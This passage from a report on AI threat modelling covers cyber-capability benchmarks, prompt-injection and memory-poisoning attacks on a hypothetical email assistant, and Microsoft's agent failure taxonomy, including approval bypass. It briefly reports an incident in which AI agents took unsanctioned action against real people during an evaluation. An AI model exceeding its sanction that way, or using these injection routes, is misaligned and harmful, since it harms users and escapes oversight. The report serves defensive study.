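The next step was to find the stages that cost attackers the most. Ten offensive security experts at Google studied 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. For each stage of an attack, they estimated the working days and expenses that a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat it without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars and called a stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the attack's total cost. Weaponisation, which includes preparing the malicious software, was a bottleneck in nine of the attacks and accounted for 36% of the cost on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck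 in seven and accounted for 19%.

Some of these averages depend heavily on a single case. The final stage, in which attackers do what they came for, cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 excluding SolarWinds, a 2020 espionage campaign. For six of the 13 attacks, only one expert made an estimate, though a second expert commented on it.

Finally, Rodriguez and colleagues needed tests of the resource-intensive stages. The framework calls for purpose-built tests, but for this first benchmark they chose 50 from the private library of Pattern Labs, a security firm. To prove it had completed a test, a model had to find a hidden piece of text using at most 30 commands.

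An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 tasks, including only one of the 12 hard ones. It did best at staying hidden (40%) and developing malware (30%), and worst at reconnaissance (11%) and exploiting software flaws (6%). Those percentages fit 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16 tasks, so one more success in reconnaissance or exploiting software flaws would have doubled the score for that category. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough abilities.

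They proposed scoring models by how much each one cuts an attacker's costs, but they mostly reported solve rates. A team using the method still has to judge how much cheaper an attack becomes when a model can solve a particular task.

### How the results aged

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro has since solved 11 of the 12 hard tasks, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. Google DeepMind allowed between 10 and 200 attempts at each task and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, so extra attempts may explain some of the progress since Gemini 2.0 Flash.

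By then, Google DeepMind had also commissioned 13 harder challenges that simulate whole multi-stage attacks. With these, the tests covered all seven chains, which the original 50 challenges had not. Gemini 3 Pro had shown skill at separate stages, but it couldn't complete any of the 13 attacks from start to finish.

Other models soon completed whole attacks. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model had completed a 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. On December 1, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder network with stronger security controls, which the two OpenAI models broke into in every completed run. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*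 (2026) reports that the speed of progress had surprised the institute.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The conditions favoured the model because its cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching and a setup error gave it a head start.

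Zero Energy also shows what threat modelling can miss. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network had been through threat modelling and a security design review, and its builders had not deliberately planted a way in, but the AI models still found attack paths. The setup error illustrates one reason this can happen, because a threat model of the design won't reveal mistakes in building it.

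The attack stages where AI helps most may also have changed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), reports that the model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, and 52% on evasion. Gemini 2.0 Flash had been weakest at exploitation and strongest at evasion. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ, but a defender who had set priorities from the March 2025 results would probably have underrated exploitation. *AI Security Priorities*, a July 2026 research agenda, still lists bottleneck analysis and the mapping of past operations as suggested projects, so the method is far from settled.

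### A table of goals and paths

A small team can combine goals and paths without 12,000 cases by making a table with adversary goals as rows and demonstrated attack paths as columns. In each cell, the team records whether that path could help an adversary achieve that goal.

Suppose the email assistant's red team has now demonstrated four paths. Testers stole a contract through the email and document paths, and sent a false invoice to the user's contacts through the invitation path. In the account path, a tester with an ordinary subscription got the assistant to write and send 300 different fraud letters to dummy addresses.

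The analysts have listed four goals an adversary might have: reading confidential mail, sending false invoices, sending fraud letters, and making the user miss a message, such as a reminder about a bid deadline.

| Goal | Email path | Document path | Invitation path | Account path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read confidential mail | Worked | Worked | Predicted | None |
| Send false invoices to the user's contacts | Predicted | Predicted | Worked | Predicted |
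| Send fraud letters to strangers | Predicted | Predicted | Predicted | Worked |
| Make the user miss a message | Untested | Untested | Untested | None |

"Worked" means testers achieved the goal by that path. "Predicted" means every necessary step has worked somewhere, but nobody has yet combined the steps for this goal, as with the untried routes in an attack graph. "Untested" means at least one necessary step remains untried. "None" means the path does not help achieve the goal, for instance because an account holder can already read their own mail.

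The last row has no working path, so it calls for a test.

A path that fits no row shows that the list of goals or impacts is incomplete. The analysts may have overlooked someone who would gain from the path, or the path may cause harm that nobody wants. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a case of unwanted harm. In July 2026, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine cyber evaluation and discovered that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. A table that listed only adversaries' goals would have no row for this, so the analysts would need to add one for the impact itself.

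A new row should name somebody who would gain from the path or somebody it would hurt, so some odd findings don't need one. If a tester persuades the assistant to write its summaries in verse, for example, the analysts can note it without adding a row.

### One revision

To test the last row, the team writes 200 hidden instructions telling the assistant to leave a bid deadline out of the morning summary. They put 50 each in emails, shared documents, calendar invitations and the description of a dummy plug-in, which the assistant reads to learn what the plug-in does. All 200 fail because the mail program itself adds every sender and subject line to the summary.

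While checking the records, however, one tester notices that the assistant keeps recommending the same stationery supplier. The plug-in's description included a sample sentence telling assistants to prefer that firm, and nobody had meant to test it. None of the four goals covers this, and the earlier list of actors included a plug-in supplier only as someone who wanted to copy the mail, so the analysts add a goal and a path.

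| Goal | Email path | Document path | Invitation path | Account path | Plug-in path (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read confidential mail | Worked | Worked | Predicted | None | Predicted |
| Send false invoices to the user's contacts | Predicted | Predicted | Worked | Predicted | Predicted |
| Send fraud letters to strangers | Predicted | Predicted | Predicted | Worked | Predicted |
| Make the user miss a message | Failed 50 times | Failed 50 times | Failed 50 times | None | Failed 50 times |
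| Steer the user's purchases (new) | Predicted | Predicted | Predicted | None | Worked |

One accidental finding led to seven new predictions. Four combine the new goal or path with something the team already knew about hidden instructions, and the other three suggest that a plug-in's description could do as much damage as a stranger's email.

Six of the seven have cells in the table. The seventh is that the same trick could slant other advice, such as which job applicant to interview. The team can add a row for it if a test succeeds.

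The finding also changes which defences are needed. The best fix for the first three attack paths was to require the user's approval for every message and stop the mail program from opening links automatically. Neither change affects the plug-in path, because there the assistant gives slanted advice without sending anything. Microsoft recommends treating all external inputs as untrusted and isolating them from the system's instructions, and the team should apply this to plug-in descriptions too. Approval doesn't stop the account path either, since the fraudster will approve each letter. The provider needs to defend against that path, for example by limiting messages to strangers.

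### When to revise

Trail of Bits' *Continuous TRAIL* (2025) suggests deciding whether to revisit a system's threat model by asking whether a change adds a component, a trust zone (a group of components that share a level of access), a threat actor, or a connection between zones. Giving the email assistant access to the company's payment system would add a component and a connection. Letting secretaries manage other people's mailboxes would add a threat actor.

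Trail of Bits advises teams to build the update into their normal approval process, so that nobody can complete a significant change without it. When the assistant gains a new tool or permission, the analysts should first ask what an attacker might want from it and add any missing goals. They can then check which existing paths reach those goals. For example, once the assistant can make payments, an attacker might steal money directly by hiding an instruction in an email.

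A team can work through all four questions and still miss the effect of a model update, because the system diagram stays the same. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview that the AI Security Institute tested could not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower. A newer version of the same model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10, up from 3 of 10 for the first version. The increase on the 32-step attack could be due to chance, but the Cooling Tower results also suggest that the newer version is more capable.

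The email assistant's team should therefore rerun all its saved attacks after every model update, including those that failed, because an entry such as "Failed 50 times" describes the old model. Rerunning a large set of tests may be impractical, so Google DeepMind uses routine evaluations to decide when to test further. It assesses a new frontier model before the first external release, then reassesses later versions if they show meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.

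Incidents can add goals, paths or both. The October 2026 theft from Binance, in which the intruders used the company's own AI tool, suggests a new path into the email assistant from inside the user's company but leaves the goals unchanged. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* recommends frequently updating descriptions of attackers, using threat intelligence, new research and data from the system itself. A team can't meet about every incident in the news, but it can quickly check whether each one would change a cell in the table or require a new cell.

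### Blind spots and separate teams

A combined process can miss whatever its first step missed. Red teamers who start with a list of goals will tend to spend their time on those goals, and analysts who start with a set of attacks will tend to think of goals that explain them. The goals and attacks may then match because one shaped the other.

Google DeepMind's framework has this problem to some extent. It started from past cases, and all seven of its chains are familiar kinds of attack. The cost survey covered what a person would need to repeat historical attacks, so it could not reveal a route that makes sense only when labour is almost free, such as trying thousands of unlikely ways in. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt, and they plan to keep updating the chains, but updates that rely on new incidents will come after the first victims have been harmed.

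More varied teams might help. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) criticises the field for concentrating on flaws in individual models and overlooking how models, users and their surroundings interact. It calls for teams that combine different kinds of expertise. These teams should notice more, but their members can still influence one another once they are all looking at the same list.

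Separate teams can avoid this by each completing one half before they compare results. The goals team learns what the assistant does and who uses it, but sees no test results. The testing team gets the working assistant but not the list of goals. Both teams submit their work on the same day, and someone else fills in the table.

The drone wargame that Walsh and colleagues ran gives this idea some support. The red team didn't know the design, and about half of its attacks surprised the defenders. But the exercise had no comparison group in which the teams worked together, so it can't show how much the separation contributed.

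The drawback of separation is that testers with no goals may waste time on harmless tricks. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise red teams to start from impact for much the same reason. The testers can choose their own targets at first and save some time for any gaps the comparison reveals.

Separate teams can also miss the same threats. Google DeepMind has outside groups test its models with their own methods, and it found the groups' cyber results for Gemini 3 Pro consistent with its internal results. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the outside testers had loosely aligned their tasks with taxonomies such as MITRE ATT&CK, which also influenced Google DeepMind's framework. Two teams that brainstorm with the same AI model could have a similar problem.

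The overlap between separate lists gives a rough idea of how much both teams missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals from one catch, release them, and count how many turn up in a second catch. If the goals team predicts n₁ paths that turn out to work, the testers find n₂ working paths, and m paths are on both lists, the estimated total is:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

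With 12 correct predictions, 10 paths from the testers and 6 in common, the estimated total is 20. The teams have found 16 different paths between them, so about four remain undiscovered. The formula assumes that the lists are independent and that all paths are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will probably find the obvious paths and miss the obscure ones, which makes the estimate too low.

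A team that is too small to split can write down the adversary's goals before anyone opens the test results, then ask an outsider to look for gaps. Trail of Bits similarly suggests including an unbiased third party when a team reviews a big design change, though it also sells this service.

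## What a year of red teaming confirmed and what had been missed

In April 2025, Microsoft's AI red team published a list of ways AI agents can fail. It then spent a year attacking deployed agents and revised the list in June 2026. Comparing the two versions is one of the few ways to see how much outside-in and inside-out threat modelling each overlook, which is the first point on which the two approaches disagree.

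### The predictions of 2025

Version 1, the white paper *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, 2025), describes 27 failure modes. Ten are "novel", meaning unique to agents. In agent impersonation, for example, an attacker adds an agent with the same name as a trusted one, and the other agents hand it their work. The other 17 already existed in AI systems but matter more in agents. They include memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants instructions in an agent's memory, and indirect prompt injection.

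*Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, Microsoft's 2026 announcement of version 2, describes version 1 as largely forward-looking and based on interviews, threat modelling across the company and early operational experience. The 2025 announcement gives testing a larger role, listing failures that Microsoft's red team had already found in the company's own agents as the first of three inputs.

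For version 1, Bryan and colleagues used failure mode and effects analysis, a method for working out how a system could fail and what would follow, whether or not anyone intends the failure. Version 1 therefore didn't start from adversary goals either, so a correct prediction in it is only weak evidence for the outside-in approach.

Memory poisoning shows how mixed the evidence is. Version 1 includes an experiment on an email assistant with long-term memory. The researchers sent it one malicious email, which led it to store a false rule about forwarding messages. Of ten later emails about the company's code, it forwarded four to an outsider. In the other six cases, it hadn't consulted its memory before replying. When the researchers told it to check its memory every time, the attack's success rate rose above 80%. Ten emails are too few for a precise rate, but a developer trying to improve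 the assistant's replies could easily make the same change.

A year later, Microsoft reported that its testers had frequently observed memory poisoning. This confirms the prediction in version 1, but the team had already carried out the attack when it made that prediction.

### The seven additions

Version 2 adds seven categories. Some concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), now the usual standard for connecting models to outside tools. Microsoft doesn't group the additions by the reason version 1 lacked them, so the last column is a judgement based on the text of version 1.

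| Added category | What goes wrong | Nearest entry in version 1 | Why it was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A plug-in, prompt template or tool description from another supplier carries instructions that change the agent's behaviour | Tool compromise | New technology, in part |
| MCP and plug-in abuse | An attacker exploits the trust that these protocols place in tools and servers | Tool compromise | New technology |
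| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect what the agent is working towards | Agent compromise | Finer division |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and the coordinating agent doesn't check | Agent impersonation, incorrect permissions | Finer division |
| Session context contamination | Material introduced early in a session biases the agent's later steps | Memory poisoning, multi-agent jailbreaks | Finer division |
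| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | Something on the screen looks harmless to people but carries instructions for the agent | Indirect prompt injection | Omission |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, memory or approval rules | None | Omission |

#### New technology

MCP-related software accumulated 99 published vulnerabilities in 2025. OpenClaw, the open-source personal assistant, appeared in January 2026, and its marketplace soon contained 336 malicious plug-ins. Microsoft gives both as reasons for the revision, so version 2 draws on public incidents and outside audits as well as the red team's own work.

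Bryan and colleagues had partly anticipated even these additions. They warned that a compromised tool could use its responses to give an agent new instructions, but they didn't mention the tool's description, which the agent reads before deciding whether to use the tool.

#### Finer divisions

Counting the new categories of goal hijacking, trust escalation and session contamination as three misses seems too harsh, because a developer who had acted on the broader entries would already have had some protection. A narrower category is still useful when it calls for a different defence. For example, restricting what an agent can write to its long-term memory does not protect against misleading material in the current session.

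#### Omissions

Microsoft says there was no category for visual attacks because computer-use agents, which operate a screen as a person would, moved from research to production only later. But Bryan and colleagues had advised developers to limit which parts of a user interface an agent can touch, so they evidently had such agents in mind.

Capability disclosure is a clearer omission. One scenario in version 1 involves an attacker who has worked out how a system of agents fits together, but none of the 27 entries covers an agent revealing this information.

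The red team had already seen both weaknesses. Its paper on testing 100 products describes the malicious instructions laid over an image and the application that revealed its internal functions. That paper came out three months before version 1, which cites it, and Bullwinkel and Minnich co-wrote both.

One possible explanation is that version 1 leaves out weaknesses that agents inherit from their models, unless being an agent adds something new. Microsoft now thinks that being an agent does add something new. In a simple chatbot, leaking the system's instructions mostly harms the developer's reputation, but in an agent the leak can show an attacker which tools to exploit.

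These two omissions are therefore poor evidence that only another year of testing could have revealed the problems. The team had the findings but didn't generalize them into classes of failure, a step inside-out threat modelling depends on.

### What the testers found most often

Microsoft reports how often its testers met each kind of failure, in words:

- Bypassing human approval was the most consistently exploited failure, at very high frequency.
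- Indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning occurred at high frequency, often together. Injection was the most reliable way in.
- Session context contamination and gradual escalation were highly effective and hard to detect.
- Capability disclosure was a key step in many of the attack paths with the highest impact.

Version 1 had listed approval bypass, injection and memory poisoning. Bryan and colleagues also called injection potentially the most significant failure for agents, because agents take in so much outside data and injection leads to other failures. The later results fit that prediction well.

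All three were among the 17 existing failure modes. The announcement gives no frequency for any of the ten novel ones, which were the bolder predictions, but there is some indirect support for them. Microsoft says a year of operational data justified each addition, so its testers probably met something like agent impersonation before it added inter-agent trust escalation. In a separate test of a live internal platform with more than 100 agents, Microsoft observed four risks that arise only when agents interact. Bryan and colleagues were right to expect problems from such interactions, although the test doesn't confirm any particular failure mode they listed.

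Microsoft also says that the year's findings falsified some predictions, but doesn't name them in its announcement. They would be especially useful to know, because false alarms are a drawback of imagining attacks in advance. It is also unclear what would have falsified a prediction. Bryan and colleagues had said that not every failure mode applies to every system, so a failed attack on one agent wouldn't refute an entry. To learn from its mistakes, a team could write predictions that a test can contradict, such as "hidden instructions in calendar invitations will work in at least 5% of attempts".

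"High frequency" is hard to interpret without the number of exercises and attempts. If testers tried to bypass approval in every exercise and tried agent impersonation in two, approval bypass would appear more often even if both attacks were equally easy. The taxonomy can also influence what testers try. Microsoft now tells red teams to make the seven new categories mandatory, so testers will probably report more of them next year whether or not agents become less secure.

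Agreement with other lists isn't fully independent confirmation either. Microsoft notes that Pete Bryan and Daniel Jones of its red team served on the expert review board for OWASP's list of the top ten risks in agentic applications.

#### A weaker cut for the email assistant

The finding about approval affects the defences recommended earlier for the email assistant. The best pair of changes included requiring the user's approval for every message, which the attack graph treated as removing a step. If attackers can often get past approval, the step becomes harder but remains on the graph.

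With the attack tree's invented probabilities, closing the hidden-instruction route completely cut the total risk from 0.153 to 0.069. If approval stops only half of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, the total falls only to 0.111, slightly worse than the 0.108 from protecting the login perfectly. An outside-in analyst could have drawn the approval step in the first week, but would have needed test results to know how much to rely on it.

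Microsoft recommends that approval requests describe the action the software is about to take, without relying on the agent's own account of it. It also recommends stricter approval for actions that are harder to undo. For the assistant, the user should see the message's real recipient and contents before agreeing to send it.

### Harms that a red team is unlikely to demonstrate

The comparison also shows what a threat model built only from red-team findings would lack. One of the novel failures in version 1 is organisational knowledge loss. In the example, a company hands its financial record-keeping to an agent, the supplier goes out of business, and nobody at the company remembers how to produce the accounts. In another entry, a vulnerable user becomes romantically attached to an agent and feels a loss when an update resets its personality.

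These harms can take months or years to develop, and neither needs an attacker. A red team could show that an agent encourages attachment or makes staff less likely to check the accounts, but it would have to infer the harm that follows. The frequency findings in Microsoft's announcement all concern security, so they are not evidence for or against these predictions. An analyst who waited for a working attack path before listing a harm would leave both out.

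Published red-team research can look more complete than it is. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* compares the known threats to agents with those that researchers have tested and documented with public materials. It labels each study by the attacks, agents and conditions involved, and warns that the labels don't mean anyone tested every combination. For example, a study labelled with both memory poisoning and multi-agent systems may have tested memory poisoning only on a single agent.

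### Counting overlooked threats in ordinary software

Microsoft's taxonomies can't give a miss rate, because nobody has a full list of the ways agents fail. Researchers have come closer to measuring one for ordinary software. *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2013) measured how well 57 master's students applied STRIDE, which checks each part of a system diagram against six kinds of threat.

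In the main part of the study, 41 of the students worked in ten teams to analyse a system for publishing digital newspapers, using about 50 pages of documentation. Most teams chose one part of the system, such as the functions that readers and advertisers use. Two security experts decided which threats in the STRIDE catalogue applied, then independently marked the teams' reports. They disagreed about fewer than 4% of the 260 threats they reviewed.

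The study used two measures:

precision = correct threats ÷ (correct threats + incorrect threats)

recall = correct threats ÷ (correct threats + overlooked threats)

| Team | Correct | Overlooked | Incorrect | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten | 21.1 | 38.7 | 4.9 | 81% | 36% |
| Most threats found | 53 | 2 | 15 | 78% | 96% |
| Fewest threats found | 8 | 52 | 7 | 53% | 13% |

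The teams were usually right about the threats they reported but missed most of the others. Median recall was only 26%, and the average was higher because one team found nearly everything. Teams that worked longer didn't seem to find more correct threats. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) reviews this study alongside later experiments and describes the values as similar.

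If a second team also found 26% of the threats, and its misses were independent of the first team's, the two together would find 1 − 0.74², or about 45%, and still miss more than half. Teams using the same catalogue would probably miss some of the same threats, so they would find less than that. A red team working without the catalogue might be a better addition than a second team using it.

The results need care when applied to AI systems. The participants were students, although they had more than the two hours of training that Scandariato and colleagues cite as the usual maximum for practitioners. STRIDE starts from a system's design, so the study doesn't measure the recall of an analyst who starts from adversary goals. No red team attacked the publishing system, so nobody knows which of the overlooked threats would have worked.

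Recall in the study is also the share of a known catalogue that a team found, so a threat outside the catalogue earned no credit, as in the OWASP scoring by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues. The catalogue for AI agents is still growing. A team that found all 27 of Microsoft's failure modes in 2025 would have had 100% recall. If version 2, which has 34 entries, kept all 27, the same work would score 79% a year later.

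### New York City's defenders

Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2018) tested threat modelling against real attackers in a field study, *The Battle for New York*. They trained 25 of the 67 employees at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computers. None of the 25 had applied a threat modelling method before.

The researchers taught a method called Center of Gravity, in which participants identify their objective, the asset it most depends on, and what that asset needs to work. They then ask what could disrupt those needs, who or what could take advantage, and how to prevent it. The method therefore starts with what the defender wants to protect and considers the adversary later. After a one-hour class, each participant applied the method to their own job in a separate session that averaged 37 minutes.

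The participants proposed 147 defensive measures. By their own account, 33% were new, 31% improved on existing defences and 36% were already in place. Two of the organisation's leaders judged that 24 of the 25 plans would address the threats they described, and that 16 had enough detail to implement immediately. After 30 days, 20 participants were using the method regularly.

The most useful evidence came from 120 days of the organisation's records. Measures the participants designed blocked 541 unique intrusion attempts, prevented the hijacking of five privileged accounts and led staff to fix three previously unknown weaknesses in web servers. Because the organisation had put these measures in former blind spots, Stevens and colleagues could connect the results to the new plans.

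These results show that a short exercise can find real gaps in an organisation that already follows security standards. There was no comparison group, so the results don't show that Center of Gravity is better than another method. The participants were volunteers, and some of the benefit may have come from giving experienced staff two hours to think about their defences. It is also unclear how many of the 541 attempts would have done any damage.

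The study doesn't count overlooked threats. The records show what the new defences caught, but an attack through a gap nobody had noticed might leave no record. The student study does count overlooked threats, but it involves no attackers. A fair comparison of outside-in and inside-out threat modelling would require giving the same system to both kinds of team, then checking their predictions against later attacks.

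### Threat models that language models draft

*ThreMoLIA* (2025), a paper about threat modelling for applications that include an LLM, cites researchers who used a quick, informal threat model to plan successful attacks on an application built on ChatGPT. In another study it cites, a threat model helped researchers attack LLMs in an electricity grid. These cases show that analysts can predict attacks that later work, but they don't show how many other attacks those threat models missed.

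*ThreMoLIA* also warns that ordinary software security practices are likely to overlook or mishandle threats specific to machine learning. An LLM could help by writing a first draft of the threat model that includes these threats, though the draft might be incomplete. It could also redraft the threat model whenever the system changes.

*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) tests how well language models assign STRIDE categories to descriptions of threats, including attacks on mobile phone networks. Some prompts included worked examples. The researchers checked the answers by hand and measured precision and recall for each category. Some outputs were unusable because the model invented a category, wrote code instead of an answer, or gave an explanation that contradicted its label.

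Recall in this experiment is not comparable to the student teams' recall, because the language models were given the threats and only had to label them. A model could label every threat correctly and still fail to identify any of them from a system diagram. The experiment is therefore more relevant to sorting a red team's findings than to finding what the team missed.

An LLM's ability to find threats is also hard to test fairly, because the model may have been trained on the list used for scoring. A recent model that proposes all ten entries on a published OWASP list may be reproducing them from its training data. To avoid this, researchers could give descriptions of several agents to a model whose training ended before June 2026 and count how many of the seven categories added in Microsoft's revision it predicts. They would also have to count false alarms, since a model that lists hundreds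 of possible failures will probably include the right ones. Goal hijacking and the other new categories that subdivide earlier ones would be weak tests, because similar categories had already been published. Capability disclosure would be a better test, since version 1 had no entry for it.

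## Whether assumed adversaries resemble real ones

A threat model can include every important attack and still be wrong about who will carry them out and how. Analysts who imagine attackers who are too clever may spend the budget on attacks that nobody attempts. They may also trust a defence that fails as soon as someone tries a new approach, if they assume that attackers never learn. This is the second point of dispute between outside-in and inside-out threat modelling, but both approaches face the problem, because an outside-in analyst has to imagine an adversary and so does a red team when it chooses what to attack.

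### Phishing without mathematics

From about 2013, much of the research on attacking machine learning relied on gradients. A gradient shows how a model's output would change if each part of its input changed slightly. An attacker who can calculate it knows which small changes to a fraudulent web page will make the model classify it as harmless.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence that anyone outside research used gradients to attack AI systems. They searched the AI Incident Database and found no incident that involved gradients. They also obtained data from a security company that uses machine learning to detect phishing pages, which imitate well-known websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 pages, and experts had to check them by hand. Most were unlike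 anything in the detector's training data.

Apruzzese and colleagues examined 100 phishing pages that had got past a detector and tried to work out how each had done it. On 25 pages the attackers had changed the style of the company's name, on 23 they had blurred the logo, and on 20 they had cropped something, according to the counts reprinted in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024). The counts for all the tricks add up to 147, so some pages used more than one. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that attackers have known these techniques for decades.

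The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers could not ask the attackers about their methods and could only infer them. A bigger problem is how the pages were selected. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial detector that handles doubtful pages in a similar way. It flags pages that clearly imitate a known brand, passes pages that resemble none, and sends the rest to human experts. If an attacker had used gradients well enough to make a page look harmless, such a detector would have passed it and the experts would never have seen it. A sample of doubtful pages therefore over-represents attackers whose evasion only partly worked. In a talk on the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues answered "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

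Laboratory attacks also often leave out a constraint on real phishers, whose pages have to fool people as well as detectors. Yuan and colleagues showed web pages to 470 people and found that real phishing pages that had got past a detector were easier to recognise than ordinary ones. Among the pages they altered themselves, those with added typing errors were the most noticeable. Draganovic and colleagues didn't tell their 126 participants that the study was about phishing. Some of the real pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, while others were easily recognised by most. A researcher who measures only whether a page gets past the detector may assume an attacker who doesn't mind losing victims.

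A much larger study found similar habits among attackers. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, ran detectors on about 451,000 real phishing sites and examined 6,000 failures by hand. Many involved simple changes, such as leaving out the logo. Others closely imitated genuine logos or exploited the way a detector works, for example by removing the login form. Ji and colleagues then altered logos themselves, using both simple changes and ones calculated from a model's internals. Both kinds could seriously weaken detectors that rely on logos. Since the calculated changes also work, phishers may prefer simple ones just because they are good enough.

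Network intrusion detection is another field with no concrete evidence that attackers use gradients, according to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which cites earlier work and reports no new search. It adds that outsiders cannot see the gradients of a working intrusion detector. However, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2025) assumes that an attacker without gradients could follow much the same strategy by making random changes and keeping the best.

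### Counting the attacker's costs

Apruzzese and colleagues explain that attackers use simple methods because these take fewer resources. An attacker picks the method that reaches the goal with the fewest resources and gives up if every method takes too many. Researchers usually measure resources by the number of queries, meaning how often the attacker has to try something on the target. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. But the third-placed team submitted first and the winner last, so the ranking would have been different if time had counted.

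Few researchers measure the cost of an attack in money. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against such attacks, among the 1,549 that four leading security conferences accepted between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a monetary figure, and none included the attacker's own labour.

Laboratory tests may also give the attacker more attempts than a working product would. Facebook's spam detection had several layers, and the first ones blocked large-scale attacks such as repeated queries. A spammer had to get past all of them, and the system did not respond immediately, which made it harder to learn from failures. An attack that needs thousands of quick attempts on one model may be blocked before it reaches that model.

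### What AI red teams leave out

Some critics say that AI red teams also imagine unrealistic attackers. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teaming and 69 about conventional cyber red teaming, and compares the stages of work that they cover. Four stages are absent from the AI papers:

- pre-engagement, when the team and the system's owner agree on the scope, the threat model and the rules
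- scanning for ways in
- analysing the vulnerabilities
- exploiting flaws in ordinary software

All the AI papers describe exploiting an AI component, which none of the cyber papers do.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* argues that AI red teams often leave their threat models implicit, test only the model and ignore easier ways to get the same result. Some jailbreak research, for example, doesn't consider whether the attacker could find the same content through a web search. Similarly, a tester might spend a week getting the email assistant to write a fraud letter when a fraudster could copy an old one in a minute. The test would be more useful if it measured what the assistant adds, such as the ability to answer hundreds of victims at once.

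Published papers don't fully record what red teams do, because a team may agree on its scope without writing about it. Microsoft's AI red team did exploit ordinary software when it attacked a video application through an outdated component. Still, four stages appear in none of the 99 papers, which suggests that few AI red teams consider them worth reporting.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* also argues that attackers follow the path of least resistance and don't care whether a flaw belongs to the AI or to the software around it. This is its reply to people who think AI systems differ in kind from ordinary software. They want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate bug bounties, and they worry that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a quickly changing field.

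That reply is convincing about attackers but less so about defenders. The same paper says that many well-known AI weaknesses, unlike most flaws in ordinary software, have no known fix, and that AI failures are often hard to explain. Majumdar and colleagues, who also want AI red teams to learn from cybersecurity, acknowledge that its practices may not transfer well to probabilistic systems. A sensible compromise would be to describe adversaries the way cyber red teams do but keep specialised methods for testing and repairing models.

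Majumdar and colleagues note that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers. They also report that most AI experts overlook insiders and that most testing is only in English. Yet an employee who wants to read a colleague's mail may not need a clever prompt, and a fraudster will write in whatever language the victims speak.

#### How time and tools shape the imagined attacker

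A team with a realistic attacker in mind may still be unable to imitate one. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) studied six early exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. Broad goals, such as finding "harmful" behaviour, were more common than specific ones. Developers hoped these would produce varied attacks, but some testers with limited time kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce.

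Real attackers also prefer easy routes, but they define success differently. A tester who can report any harmful output will look for the one that is easiest to produce, while the business rival will look for the easiest way to get one particular contract. Feffer and colleagues suggest asking before an exercise whether the testers' resources realistically match the adversary's. The rival might have several months and a modest budget, which would be hard to reproduce in an exercise that lasts an afternoon.

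Software tools also limit what a red team can test. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined 23 tools for red teaming and related evaluations, 18 of which could run tests directly on a model. It compares choosing a tool to equipping a team that has permission to try to rob a bank's vault. Lockpicks help the team test the building, and personnel files help it test whether an employee will open the vault, so a team with only lockpicks learns very little about the employees.

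Every tool likewise has a built-in threat model. NVIDIA's Garak is convenient for running many prepared tests, mainly of prompt injection, but hard to adapt. The AI Security Institute's Inspect is more flexible, but teams must supply their own test data and code. CSET warns that a team without programming skills may have to accept the threat model of whatever tool it can operate. More than half of the tools also use AI to judge the results, and CSET found nothing in their documentation about how reliable those judgements are.

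### Why test against the worst case

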